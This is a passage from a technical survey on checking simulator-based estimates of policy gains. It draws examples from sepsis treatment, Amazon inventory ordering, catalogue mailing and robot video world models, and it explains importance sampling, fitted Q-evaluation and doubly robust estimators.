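Cornish and colleagues narrow the limits by conditioning on measurements taken during treatment. They select patients whose measurements stayed within chosen ranges for as long as their treatment followed the sequence under test. For example, clinicians may rarely give a drug overall but nearly always give it after a patient's blood pressure falls. The limits are narrow for patients who had such a fall, because few of them received anything else.

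They tested the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of human physiology, on 11,677 sepsis patients from the MIMIC-III intensive-care database. They used a random 5 per cent of the patients to choose 1,442 hypotheses about 14 measurements over the first four hours of care, and tested these hypotheses on the remaining patients. After correcting for the number of tests, they rejected at least one hypothesis for ten of the 14 measurements. Pulse consistently underestimated blood chloride and skin temperature, and overestimated sodium and glucose. For chloride, they rejected 24 of 94 hypotheses using the narrower limits and one of 46 using Manski's original limits.

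The study also shows that comparing simulated outcomes directly with the log can mislead. The simulator's output for blood bicarbonate was closer to the observed average in one group of patients than in another, but the test rejected the simulator for the group with the closer match.

Suppose 95 per cent of one group received a treatment and 90 per cent of those recovered. Treating everyone would then give a recovery rate between 85.5 and 90.5 per cent, so a simulator that predicts 93 per cent is wrong. If only 20 per cent of another group received the treatment, and 90 per cent of those recovered, treating everyone could give any rate between 18 and 98 per cent. A simulator that predicts 60 per cent for this second group could be right, even though its prediction is much further from the observed 90 per cent.

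From a rejection, the analyst learns which outputs to distrust, and the result is reliable under weak assumptions, mainly that the patients are independent and that the process will not change. A rejection doesn't measure the error in a policy's estimated gain. Failing to reject is only weak evidence that the model is accurate when the limits are wide, as they are for most actions that the old policy rarely took.

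### An inventory simulator and two deployments

A more direct check is to deploy the target policy and compare the observed outcomes with the simulated ones. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas et al., 2026) reports this comparison for two stock-ordering policies at Amazon. One ran for a year on about 20,000 randomly chosen products, and the other ran for three months on about 100,000.

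Their simulator has an advantage over a model of customers or patients. It replays recorded demand, prices and delivery times, on the assumption that the firm's orders do not influence them, and calculates most of the consequences with known equations. If I is the stock on hand after a week's deliveries and D is that week's demand, then

sales = min(D, I) and remaining stock = max(I − D, 0).

These equations hold whatever policy placed the orders. No similar equation shows whether a customer will stay after receiving a new letter.

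Each week, the researchers restarted the simulator from the actual state of the warehouse, let the deployed policy place its orders, and compared the simulated total volume of arriving goods with the real total. The average absolute error was 13.2 per cent in the first deployment and 11.8 per cent in the second. The simulator used actual demand, so these figures exclude the error in forecasting demand.

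For single products the match was looser. In the first deployment, the researchers regressed each real quantity on its simulated counterpart, with a line through the origin, so that a slope of 1 means the right scale. They did this with the weekly restarts and again with one continuous simulation:

| Quantity | Slope, weekly restarts | R² | Slope, continuous | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
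| Arriving goods | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Stock | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| Sales | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

So real orders were about 0.70 of simulated ones by this measure. The simulator didn't necessarily order too much in total. If it orders 10 units of one product and none of another, and the firm really orders 7 and 3, the slope is 0.7 although both totals are 10. Wang and colleagues suggest that practical constraints changed the orders before they went out, but they can't identify the cause from their data. When they fed the real orders, arrivals and sales into the stock equations, the calculated stock matched real stock closely (R² = 0.95), so they attribute the remaining gaps to the learned parts of the simulator.

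The simulator was better calibrated for products that ran under the deployed policy than for those that stayed on the old one. Wang and colleagues point out that some of this difference is expected, because for the second group they compared simulated results of the new policy with real results of the old one. That comparison can't separate errors in the simulator from real differences between the policies.

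Random assignment also allowed a kind of negative control. If orders don't affect demand, prices or delivery times, these should be the same on average for products under the new and old policies. Prices and costs showed no significant difference. Demand and delivery times differed by small but statistically significant amounts, so replaying them is only approximately right. If the confidence intervals treat every week of every product as a separate observation, they are too narrow, and these differences may be less certain than they appear.

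The study's main purpose was to forecast the volume of arriving goods under a new policy. In the second deployment, a forecasting network trained on simulated data from the new policy had errors of 9.4 to 15.3 per cent, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. The same network trained on real data from earlier policies had errors of 25.2 to 28.1 per cent. The simulated data was therefore more useful for forecasting, even though the simulation was imperfect. Correcting the forecasts with the first weeks of real data reduced the error further in some cases, including one from 9.4 to 6.9 per cent.

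These are good results for capacity planning, but they concern the volume of goods, not profit, so they don't show how accurately the simulator would have predicted the policy's gain. A 12 per cent error in volume could have little effect on the difference between two policies if it affects both equally, or it could be larger than the whole gain.

### A catalogue policy in the field

In *Dynamic Catalog Mailing Policies* (2006), Simester, Sun and Tsitsiklis optimised a mailing policy for a women's clothing catalogue and then tested it on customers. They used essentially the same records as Mannor and colleagues did in their later analysis, but with 1,000 states instead of Mannor's 64. They built the states from 13 variables describing the season and each customer's purchases and past mailings, and estimated the transition probabilities by counting transitions in the records.

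The method needs both mailed and unmailed customers in every state, and the data included both because the firm regularly ran randomised tests and changed its mailing rules over time. Overall, the firm mailed 59 per cent of customers in each period, but the figure was 93 per cent for some of the most valuable customers and 9 per cent for some of the less valuable. When choosing whom to mail among customers who had bought nothing for three years, the firm also used outside information that the researchers didn't have. The researchers recognised that this could bias the estimates, so they did not optimise the policy for those customers.

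The predicted value per customer depended heavily on the interest rate used for discounting. The researchers also optimised the policy twice, once with 1.64 million customers and once with 100,000:

| Monthly interest rate | Firm's policy | Optimised, 1.64 million customers | Optimised, 100,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $11.29 | $12.36 (+9%) | $13.20 (+17%) |
| 5% | $35.45 | $42.40 (+20%) | $44.90 (+27%) |
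| 3% | $55.82 | $74.14 (+33%) | $78.31 (+40%) |
| 0.87% | $141.29 | $260.03 (+84%) | $275.45 (+95%) |

The smaller sample gave the higher estimate at every interest rate. A policy learned from less data should be worse on average, so the extra gain is almost certainly due to the optimiser's curse. Simester and colleagues knew about this bias and recommend re-estimating the value on fresh data. Analysts can use the same comparison as a warning sign. If the claimed gain rises when the procedure runs on a random tenth of the log, part of the gain estimated from the full log is probably false too.

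The researchers then tested the policy in a large-scale field trial. They say the findings support the model but also show that it needed improvements. This is encouraging, but it doesn't confirm a particular predicted gain, such as the 84 per cent.

A trial can confirm some of these predictions much sooner than others. If profits arrive evenly over time, the first year accounts for 81 per cent of a customer's value at a monthly interest rate of 15 per cent, but only 10 per cent at a rate of 0.87 per cent. A one-year trial could therefore test most of the 9 per cent gain predicted at the higher rate, but most of the 84 per cent gain predicted at the lower rate would come after the trial ended.

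The timing of costs also complicates the comparison. At the lowest interest rate, the optimised policy mails 76 per cent of customers in each period instead of 59. The firm pays for the extra catalogues immediately, but some of the resulting purchases come much later. The policy could therefore lose money at first and still be profitable in the long run. It could also produce early gains that don't last.

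For a fair comparison, the analyst should simulate the trial itself, starting both policies from the states of the customers in the trial and running them for as long as the trial lasted. The analyst can then compare the predicted difference in profit between the policies with the observed difference, month by month. If the predicted and observed differences diverge in the first months, there is little reason to trust the predictions for later years.

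### Robot policies in video models

Robotics offers many more such comparisons. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) trained a model to generate video of what would follow from a robot's actions. They let policies act in the generated video and had a vision-language model, GPT-4o, judge whether the robot completed its task. In this part of the study, the true success rates came from LIBERO, a conventional software simulator, rather than from real robots.

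They first evaluated OpenVLA, a robot-control policy whose own LIBERO runs were part of the video model's training data. Then they added random noise to its actions, which produced unfamiliar and much worse policies:

| Policy | Success in LIBERO | Success in the video model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, average of four groups of tasks | 67% | 42% |
| With noise of 0.1 | 9% | 50% |
| With noise of 0.2 | 6% | 28% |
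| With noise of 0.5 | 0% | 12% |

The video model underestimated the familiar policy on all four groups of tasks and overestimated all three unfamiliar policies. Quevedo and colleagues stress that it preserved the ranking. It did rank the three noisy policies correctly, and it put the four groups of tasks in the right order for the original policy.

But the ranking fails when the familiar policy is compared with the unfamiliar ones. In simulation, replacing OpenVLA with its slightly noisy version appears to raise the success rate by 8 points, if the four groups of tasks count equally, but it actually lowers it by 57. The standard error of the 50 per cent is 15 points, so chance could explain the apparent gain but could not plausibly explain why so large a loss disappeared. Simulating both policies in the same model cancels any error they share, but that doesn't help here because the two errors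 have opposite signs and both increase the claimed gain.

*WorldGym*, a later version of the work by Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, compares the video model with real robots and reports a high correlation between simulated and real success. It also finds that the model preserves the ranking of different versions, sizes and training stages of a policy. *WorldEval* (2025) ran over 1,000 real trials and judged its video model by correlation and by a penalty for ranking policies in the wrong order. *PlayWorld* (2026), whose model learned from a robot's undirected play, reports a correlation of 0.88.

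None of these measures shows whether a model gets the size of a gain right. Suppose the simulated success rate is a + bx, where x is the real rate and b is positive. The correlation is then 1 and the ranking is perfect, whatever a and b are. If the analyst simulates both policies, the estimated gain is b times the true one. If the old policy's rate comes from real trials and only the new policy is simulated, the estimated gain is

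a + bx_new − x_old,

which can be positive when the policies are equally good.

*ProWorld* (2026) reports such a line for 12 combinations of policy and task. With rates in per cent, the first version of its model gave 0.76x + 18.4. Adding recordings of failed attempts to the training data changed this to 0.82x + 10.5. The correlation rose only from 0.93 to 0.95, but the overestimate for a policy that succeeds 10 per cent of the time fell from 16 percentage points to 9.

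On the improved line, the simulator overestimates policies that succeed less than about 58 per cent of the time and underestimates better ones. If the old and new policies both succeed 20 per cent of the time, the new policy's simulated result would therefore appear 7 points better than the old policy's real result. If both policies ran in the simulator, a real improvement from 20 to 60 per cent would appear as 33 points instead of 40. The same simulator can thus inflate or shrink a gain, depending on whether the baseline is real or simulated. *DreamTrue* also found the largest overestimates for the weakest policies.

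Part of the inflation can come from the automatic judge that scores the videos. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) checked its judge on 48 videos of real robots, half of them successes and half failures. The judge scored every success correctly but also scored six of the 24 failures as successes. If it makes this error at the same rate in general, a policy with a true success rate of 10 per cent will score 32.5 per cent even if the video model is perfect, and a policy with a true rate of 90 per cent will score 92.5 per cent. The sample is small, but the check is easy to repeat and separates the judge's errors from those of the video model.

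The real success rates are often imprecise too. *PlayWorld* used 20 real trials per policy, which gives a standard error of 11 percentage points for a policy that succeeds half the time. A study would need about 390 trials of each policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 50 to 60 per cent. A small study can therefore show that a simulator distinguishes poor policies from good ones, but not that it measures modest gains correctly.

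Correlations based on few policies are also unreliable. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested six video models on two real tasks, sweeping up rubbish and collecting clothes, with four versions of a policy for each task. The most accurate model varied with the task and the aspect of performance measured. With only four policies, even a correlation of 0.9 is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

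According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), agreement also depends on which policies are tested. A simulator tuned on familiar versions of a policy may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the generated video. An analyst who has optimised a policy in the simulator should include policies optimised the same way in the real-robot tests, because a high correlation for other policies may not hold for them.

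## Tracing a gain to the transitions that produce it

A model can pass a replay test even if nearly all of its estimated gain comes from a few records. An exact formula shows which states the gain comes from, and the analyst can then check how many records support the model's predictions in those states.

### Splitting the gain by state

Write μ for the behaviour policy and π for the target policy. Suppose a simulated customer is under π for n periods and under μ from then on. With n = 0 the customer's value is V_μ, and as n grows it approaches V_π. Each time the analyst postpones the changeover by one period, the value changes only because of the action in that period. Adding up all these changes gives the performance-difference formula,

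V_π − V_μ = Σₛ d_π(s) × [Q_μ(s,π) − V_μ(s)].

Here d_π(s) is the target policy's occupancy of state s, and Q_μ(s,π) is the value of starting in s, following π for one period and μ afterwards. The bracket is zero in any state where the two policies act alike, so only states where they differ contribute. For the new letter with the false 95 per cent, the bracket is 0.95 × 0.05 × 6.90 = 0.328 for an active customer. In the model she spends 10.26 discounted periods in that state, and multiplying the two figures again gives 3.36.

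The formula holds only if both values come from the same model, so the analyst can't use the logged average as the baseline here.

### An audit of a small model

Suppose the firm's customers are regular (spending $10 a month), occasional ($4), dormant (nothing) or lost for good. The two letters have identical effects. The log has thousands of records of the usual letter in every state, and its estimates happen to be exact. The firm has rarely sent the new letter to dormant customers:

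| State and letter | Records | Next month: regular | Occasional | Dormant | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, usual | 20,000 | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| Regular, new | 2,400 | 80.5% | 14.5% | 5% | 0% |
| Occasional, usual | 7,500 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Occasional, new | 900 | 21% | 60% | 19% | 0% |
| Dormant, usual | 10,000 | 5% | 0% | 75% | 20% |
| Dormant, new | 15 | 20% | 0% | 60% | 20% |

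At γ = 0.95, a regular customer is worth $71.33 under the usual letter and $90.39 if the firm always sends the new one, a claimed gain of 27 per cent. The audit begins by computing each state's contribution and putting the number of records beside it:

| State | Benefit of one month with the new letter | Discounted months in the state | Contribution | Share of gain | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
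| Dormant | $8.48 | 1.96 | $16.65 | 87% | 15 |
| Occasional | $0.57 | 2.57 | $1.45 | 8% | 900 |
| Regular | $0.12 | 8.01 | $0.96 | 5% | 2,400 |

Most of the gain comes from the three customers, out of 15, who became regular again. If the true rate were 5 per cent, three or more of 15 would become regular again about 4 per cent of the time, and a model with hundreds of state-action pairs will contain many such chance results.

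The analyst then replaces the suspect estimate and recomputes the gain. Pooling the records of both letters for dormant customers gives a return rate of 503/10,015, or 5.02 per cent, and the gain falls from 27 to under 3 per cent. A milder correction adds 50 imaginary records at the usual letter's rates to the 15 real ones, which puts the new letter's return rate at 8.5 per cent and the gain at 9 per cent. Subtracting the dormant customers' $16.65 from the original gain would leave $2.41, slightly more than the pooled model's gain of $1.96, because the other two contributions also shrink when fewer customers come back.

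The split also depends on which version of the formula the analyst uses. In the reverse version, which uses the behaviour policy's occupancy and the target policy's values, dormant customers account for 91 per cent of the same total instead of 87. If the two versions rank the states very differently, the analyst should recompute the gain with each suspect estimate replaced rather than rely on either ranking.

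Pooling assumes that the letters work equally well on dormant customers, so it would also remove a real effect. The audit shows the firm that the claim depends on 15 records and where to get more. If the true rate is 5 per cent, sending the new letter to about 40 other dormant customers would give an 80 per cent chance of rejecting the model's estimate of 20 per cent.

Record counts do not reveal confounding: the false gain in the treatment example has 500 treated records behind it.

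When a model has too many states to list, the analyst can estimate the contributions from rollouts of the target policy. The analyst records γᵗ[Q_μ(s,a) − V_μ(s)] at every simulated step, then sums the values by ward, dose or any other grouping an expert can interpret.

### Six patients in intensive care

*Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) did something similar with a real model, but ranked states by how rare the recommended action was rather than by how much it contributed to the gain. It rebuilt a sepsis treatment policy that Komorowski and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. The data covered 20,090 intensive-care admissions. The model sorts them into 750 states and has 25 possible actions, each a combination of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

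One state occurred 632 times in the training data. Clinicians' most common choice in that state was very little fluid and no vasopressors. They chose it 161 times, and 148 of those patients survived. The learned policy recommended 848 millilitres of fluid and a substantial vasopressor dose, which clinicians had chosen six times. All six patients survived, so the model rated this treatment higher. If its true survival rate were the same as the common treatment's, all six patients would still survive about 60 per cent of the time.

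Other states showed the same pattern. In the 100 states where the recommended action was rarest, that action had an average of 6.4 records, compared with 154.5 for the most common action. These states account for 26 per cent of the training transitions. Clinicians usually gave no vasopressors in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended vasopressors in 87.

Ji and colleagues also read patients' notes alongside simulated courses of treatment. One patient with advanced lung cancer and pneumonia had died, yet in all five simulations he was alive 90 days later. The policy had recommended only sparing use of fluids and vasopressors, which would be very unlikely to prevent his death. Some simulated stays ended within four hours.

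The early endings arose because the original study cut each record after 20 four-hour steps and attached the patient's 90-day outcome directly to the last one, so a patient still in intensive care appeared to leave at that moment. The model does not track elapsed time, so it also predicts these false exits at earlier steps. Clinicians would normally wean a patient off vasopressors before discharge. Among simulated stays under the learned policy that ended in discharge and survival, however, 53 per cent ended with the patient still on these drugs, compared with 5 per cent in the training data.

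Ji and colleagues found specific errors that a summary figure would have hidden. They did not correct these errors and re-estimate the policy's value, so the study does not show how much of the policy's estimated gain was false.

### Replaying an episode with the same luck

A counterfactual trajectory, as described earlier, reruns a recorded episode with the same chance events but the target policy's actions.

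Oberst and Sontag infer those chance events with a construction called Gumbel-max. For each period of a recorded episode, it works as follows:

1. List the model's probability p of each possible next state, given the recorded state and action, and take logarithms.
2. Draw a random number g for each possible next state, using g = −log(−log u) with u uniform between 0 and 1. This is the standard Gumbel distribution.
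3. Add g to log p. The next state is the one with the highest total. Over many draws, this rule reproduces the model's probabilities exactly.
4. Discard every draw whose winner is not the next state in the record. The remaining draws represent the luck that could have produced what happened.
5. Keep those values of g, substitute the probabilities for the target policy's action, and see which next state now wins.

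The counterfactual episode repeats the record until the two policies choose different actions. If it then reaches a different state, each later period uses the probabilities for the state the episode is in, with the luck inferred for the same period of the record. Rejecting draws can be slow, so Oberst and Sontag also describe a way to sample directly from the draws that would be kept.

Take a dormant customer whom the firm lost after sending the usual letter. Here is one draw that fits the record:

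| Next state | g | log p + g, usual letter | log p + g, new letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 2.2 | −0.80 | **0.59** |
| Dormant | 0.1 | −0.19 | −0.41 |
| Lost | 1.9 | **0.29** | 0.29 |

With the same random draw, this customer would have become a regular if she had received the new letter. Across all the draws that fit the record, she becomes a regular in 13 per cent, and the firm still loses her in the other 87 per cent.

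She never stays dormant because Gumbel-max satisfies a condition that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability. Under this condition, an outcome can change from i to j only if the new action multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than that of i. The new letter multiplies the estimated probability of becoming regular by 4, of staying dormant by 0.8 and of leaving by 1. Her outcome can therefore change from lost to regular, but not from lost to dormant.

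The estimated gain is the average, over all episodes in the log, of the counterfactual return minus the recorded return. This splits the gain by episode rather than by state, which is how the performance-difference formula splits it.

### A simulated sepsis ward

Oberst and Sontag tested the method on a simple simulator of sepsis. Patients have four vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. One in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more. At each step, clinicians can give any combination of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. A patient leaves hospital when all four signs are normal and all treatment has stopped, and dies when at least three signs are abnormal. The reward is 1 for leaving hospital, −1 for death, and 0 if neither happens within 20 steps.

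The behaviour policy was optimal, computed with full knowledge of the simulator, except that it took a random alternative action 5 per cent of the time. The researchers generated 1,000 episodes with it and deleted glucose and diabetes from the log. They fitted a transition model by counting transitions, assumed that any action never seen in a state led to death, and computed the policy with the highest value in that model.

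This policy was much worse than the one it would have replaced, but both of the usual estimates favoured it. One was a simulation in the fitted model. The other was weighted importance sampling, which divides the weighted returns by the sum of the weights. The researchers then repeated the whole experiment 100 times, with and without the deletions:

| Average reward | Glucose and diabetes hidden | Nothing hidden |
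|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy, observed | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Target policy, simulated in the model | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Target policy, importance sampling on the same episodes | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Target policy, importance sampling on fresh episodes | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| Target policy, true | −0.27 | −0.19 |

With the variables hidden, the model predicted a gain of 0.50, but the true result was a loss of 0.58. The model still predicted a gain when it could use every variable, so hiding them was only part of the problem. The full model has 1,440 states instead of 144, so many of its estimates from 1,000 episodes are noisy. Reusing the episodes mattered too. On fresh episodes, the importance sampling estimates were no longer clearly higher for the worse policy, but they ranged from about −0.9 to almost 1, nearly the whole possible range. Oberst and Sontag say they can't conclusively separate the effects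 of hidden variables from those of small samples.

The counterfactual estimate of the average reward was about as optimistic as the ordinary simulation, since both use the same wrong probabilities. The method was still useful for finding charts that a clinician should read. For each of the 1,000 patients, the researchers drew five counterfactual episodes and compared the most common outcome with the recorded one. This identified the roughly 10 per cent of patients who had died but who, according to the model, would most likely have gone home under the target policy.

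In their example, the patient's recorded glucose was dangerously low at several points where the target policy would have stopped all treatment, yet all five counterfactual episodes ended in discharge. A reviewer with the full chart would immediately see that this patient was not well enough to be discharged.

The mistake came from how discharge works in the simulator. The model left out glucose, one of the four vital signs. Glucose was usually normal, so in the log, stopping treatment when the other three signs were normal usually led to discharge. But the behaviour policy had access to glucose and could take it into account when stopping treatment. Finding the error required information from outside the model. A count of records would probably not have raised suspicion, because stopping treatment in that state was common.

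The researchers knew in advance which factor they had hidden, and it was in the chart. In a real hospital, the missing factor may not be in the notes.

### Many mechanisms fit the same data

The usual objection to counterfactual trajectories, raised earlier, is that data cannot identify the mechanism, and Gumbel-max is only one of many that fit. Under Gumbel-max, the new letter in the example would have turned 13 per cent of the lost dormant customers into regular ones. Under other mechanisms with the same probabilities, it would have turned none or all of them.

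One response is to compute the whole range of possible values. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) warns that without further assumptions this range is often too wide to be useful, as it is here, and that the loose limits compound over many periods. The paper therefore adds two assumptions, counterfactual stability and monotonicity. Under monotonicity, the outcome that occurred can't be less likely in the counterfactual than its overall probability under the new action, and an outcome that was possible but didn't occur can't be more likely than its overall probability. With both assumptions, the share of lost customers who would have become regular lies between 0 and 20 per cent. The upper limit is the new letter's estimated rate for all dormant customers, which applies because the lost customers could have become regular but didn't.

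The 2025 bounds treat the transition probabilities as known. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) replaces each probability with a confidence interval and finds limits that hold for every set of probabilities in the intervals and every mechanism that satisfies the two assumptions. In a small grid world where the target policy's true value was 333, the limits averaged 183 and 398 over 100 recorded episodes when the model was learned from 10,000 simulated paths. They narrowed to 241 and 389 with a million paths, and were still 249 and 387 with the exact probabilities.

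So even unlimited data would leave a wide range, although the same probabilities determine the policy's average value exactly. An analyst who wants only the average gain should therefore not estimate it with counterfactuals, because asking about individual episodes adds uncertainty.

Lally and colleagues also looked for the best changes to a recorded sequence of actions, and judged them by their value under the least favourable mechanism. In the game Frozen Lake, their method's policies averaged 34.6 on this measure and those from Gumbel-max averaged −4.8. The comparison favours their method, since it optimises for the least favourable mechanism and Gumbel-max does not. But it shows that conclusions drawn from Gumbel-max can depend heavily on an assumption nobody can check. Neither set of bounds handles hidden confounding, which Lally and colleagues leave to future work, so neither would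 have corrected the error about glucose.

Other researchers have tried different mechanisms, including bijective causal models, which the 2025 paper mentions. In these models, each noise value corresponds to exactly one outcome for a given state and action. Comparing the episodes that several mechanisms select would show how much the selection depends on the mechanism, but agreement between them wouldn't prove that any of them is right.

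Expert review depends less on the choice of mechanism. If the analyst uses counterfactuals only to choose which charts a clinician reads, a poor mechanism wastes some of the clinician's time, but the clinician still judges each case on the evidence in the chart. Ji and colleagues avoided assuming a mechanism by starting ordinary simulations from recorded states. Chance events in these simulations differed from those the real patients experienced, so a single surprising recovery meant little, but five recoveries out of five in a patient with advanced lung cancer were worth investigating.

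### Finding the steps where a simulation went wrong

After a policy fails in practice, the analyst can compare the real episode with the simulation. The two may differ at many time steps, but most of these differences did not affect the result. In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to identify the time steps where the differences mattered.

The method reruns the failed episode many times. In each rerun, some time steps follow the world model and the rest follow reality, and the method measures how much of the lost reward is recovered. It then gives each step a Shapley value, which is the average change in recovered reward when that step is switched to the world model, over all possible orders of switching the steps.

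Suppose an episode lost 6 points because of errors at steps A and B. Switching A alone recovers 4 points, switching B alone recovers none, and switching both recovers all 6. Step A adds 4 points if it is switched first and 6 if it is switched second, so its Shapley value is the average, 5. Step B adds 0 points if it is switched first and 2 if it is switched second, so its Shapley value is 1. The two values add up to the 6 points lost.

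Computing this for every step of a long episode would take far too many reruns. Li and colleagues therefore split the episode in half, treat each half as a single step, discard any part with a negligible value and keep splitting the rest. This works if only a few steps matter and their effects all have the same sign. If one error hurt the policy and another in the same half helped it, the two could cancel, and the method might discard both.

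The researchers planted faults in three games and tested each setting ten times:

- In Pong, the screen went black at random moments, and in one episode the score fell from 21 to 15. Removing just one or two of the blackouts restored the full score, depending on the length of the episode. One of them came more than 50 steps before the first lost point.
- In CoinRun, either coins cost 10 points instead of earning them, or a gust of wind made some of the player's jumps fall short.
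- In a small maze, the game deducted a fixed penalty at one, two or five random steps of an episode up to a million steps long.

Removing the faults the method ranked highest recovered the whole loss in every reported setting. A version without the repeated splitting did as well in Pong episodes of up to 300 steps, but at 300 steps it needed about 4,200 reruns, compared with 34 for the full method. The version without splitting succeeded in one test out of ten at 500 steps and in none at 1,000. SHAP and LIME, two general tools for explaining a model's predictions, failed in most of the longer episodes.

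The perfect record partly reflects how the researchers scored the method. In Pong, nobody knew beforehand which blackouts mattered, so the researchers counted them using the method's own ranking, removing its top choices one by one until the score recovered. The maze is a cleaner test because they knew exactly where the penalties were, and the method found all of them. However, the method identifies moments in an episode, not the faulty part of a model, so a developer still has to work out why the prediction at step 536 was wrong.

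None of the tests used a learned world model. The researchers used the unaltered game as the model and the altered game as reality, so they could restart "reality" from any point and see what would have happened after a switched step. A hospital or a mail-order firm can't do this and would have to fill in the rest of the episode from a model, with whatever errors it contains. The method also needs a recorded failure of the target policy, so it can help only after a pilot.

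## Checking the gain with other estimators and with bounds

Analysts often support a simulated gain by showing that fitted Q-evaluation or importance sampling also gives a positive estimate of the gain. How much this agreement strengthens the evidence depends on which of the transition model's faults the other methods share.

### Reweighting the log

Importance sampling estimates the target policy's value from outcomes that really happened. For each period of a logged trajectory, the analyst divides the probability of the logged action under the target policy π by its probability under the behaviour policy μ:

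ρₜ = π(aₜ|sₜ) / μ(aₜ|sₜ).

The product of these ratios over periods 1 to t is the trajectory's weight, ρ₁:ₜ. With n trajectories of H periods and discounted returns G, the estimate is

V̂ = (1/n) Σ ρ₁:H G.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives an example with a log of 12 trajectories, in which a coin toss determined whether to replace an engine in each of four periods. The target policy follows a fixed rule, so ρ is 2 when the logged action matches the rule and 0 when it doesn't. Only one trajectory matches the rule in all four periods, so the other 11 contribute nothing to the estimate. That trajectory has a weight of 2⁴ = 16 and a return of 2.22, which gives an estimate of 16 × 2.22 / 12 = 2.97. The true value is 2.05.

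Two variants are less erratic. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the ratios up to that period, since later actions can't affect it. It gives 1.84 here. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. It is biased in small samples but usually varies much less, and its per-decision form gives 2.22.

The unweighted versions are unbiased if the analyst knows μ, μ depends only on recorded information, and the log can contain every action the target policy would take. When the last condition fails in a problem with a single decision, the estimate leaves out the reward of the missing actions, which amounts to scoring them as zero, as Tang and Wiens (2023) restate in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*.

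Whether this makes the policy look better or worse depends on how the analyst scores outcomes. Suppose clinicians treat all of 50 severe patients, 25 of whom die, and none of 50 mild patients, 5 of whom die. To evaluate a policy of never treating, importance sampling gives the mild patients a weight of 1 and the severe ones 0. With a reward of 1 for survival, its estimate is 0.45, well below the clinicians' 0.70, but with −1 for death it is −0.05, well above their −0.30. Weighted importance sampling gives 90 per cent survival because it averages over the mild patients only.

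The average weight reveals the problem. It should be close to 1 when the log covers the target policy, and here it is 0.5.

### Effective sample size

Even with full coverage, a few trajectories can dominate the estimate. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²,

where w is a trajectory's weight. It equals n when all the weights are equal and 1 when one trajectory has all the weight.

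Even small differences between policies reduce the effective sample size. If clinicians choose one of two drugs 70 per cent of the time and the target policy chooses it 90 per cent of the time, 1,000 patients give an effective sample size of roughly 175 after ten decisions and 30 after 20. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) describes importance sampling as picking out the trajectories that match the new policy, and warns that few trajectories get any weight if that policy is deterministic.

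A reasonable ESS doesn't prove that the estimate is sound. In the example with severe and mild patients, the ESS is 50 out of 100, although the log contains no information about untreated severe patients. The heaviest trajectories may also be too rare to appear in the log at all. In a simulated home-visiting programme, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calculates that the variance of the weights rises from 256 over 16 periods to 73,000 over 32 and 5.8 billion over 64, but an estimate from 100,000 simulated episodes gave a lower variance for 64 periods than for 32.

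### Fitted Q-evaluation and the doubly robust estimator

FQE estimates Q(s,a), the value of taking action a in state s and following the target policy afterwards. From a current guess Qₖ, each round finds the function Q that minimises

Σ [r + γQₖ(s′,π) − Q(s,a)]²

over the logged transitions, where Qₖ(s′,π) averages over the target policy's actions in the next state. After the last round, the analyst averages Q(s,π) over the starting states. FQE avoids products of ratios, but it needs a sufficient state and a family of functions that can represent Q.

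Jiang and Li extended the doubly robust estimator, introduced earlier for single decisions, to sequences. It corrects a value estimate such as FQE's by working backwards from the end of each trajectory:

V̂ₜ = Q̂(sₜ,π) + ρₜ [rₜ + γV̂ₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ,aₜ)].

If Q̂ is zero everywhere, this is per-decision importance sampling. If Q̂ is accurate, the bracket is usually small, so the weights add less error to the estimate. The estimate is unbiased in large samples if either Q̂ or the behaviour probabilities are right. Jiang and Li say that the analyst must keep the records used for the correction separate from those used to choose the policy or fit Q̂.

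Suppose the firm chooses between its letters by coin toss, and the model predicts that 95 per cent of customers will stay after the new letter when the true figure is 90 per cent. The error among customers who got the new letter averages −0.05. They are half of all customers and each has a weight of 2, so the correction averages −0.05 over all customers and the estimate for one period becomes 0.90.

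In the confounded treatment example, the model predicts that 94.8 per cent of treated patients will stay active, and 94.8 per cent did. The average error is zero, so the estimator corrects nothing.

The table sets out which faults bias which method. It assumes that the behaviour probabilities are right except where it says otherwise.

| Fault | Transition model | FQE | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
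|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong functional form | Biased | Biased | Not affected | Not affected |
| Different cases merged into one state | Biased | Biased | Not affected | Not affected |
| Wrong behaviour probabilities | Not affected | Not affected | Biased | Not affected if Q̂ is right |
| Action absent from the log | Extrapolates | Extrapolates | Leaves it out | Relies on Q̂ |
| Hidden confounding | Biased | Biased | Biased | Biased |
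| Misdated actions or leaked information | Biased | Biased | Biased | Biased |
| Policy chosen on the same records | Biased | Biased | Biased | Biased |

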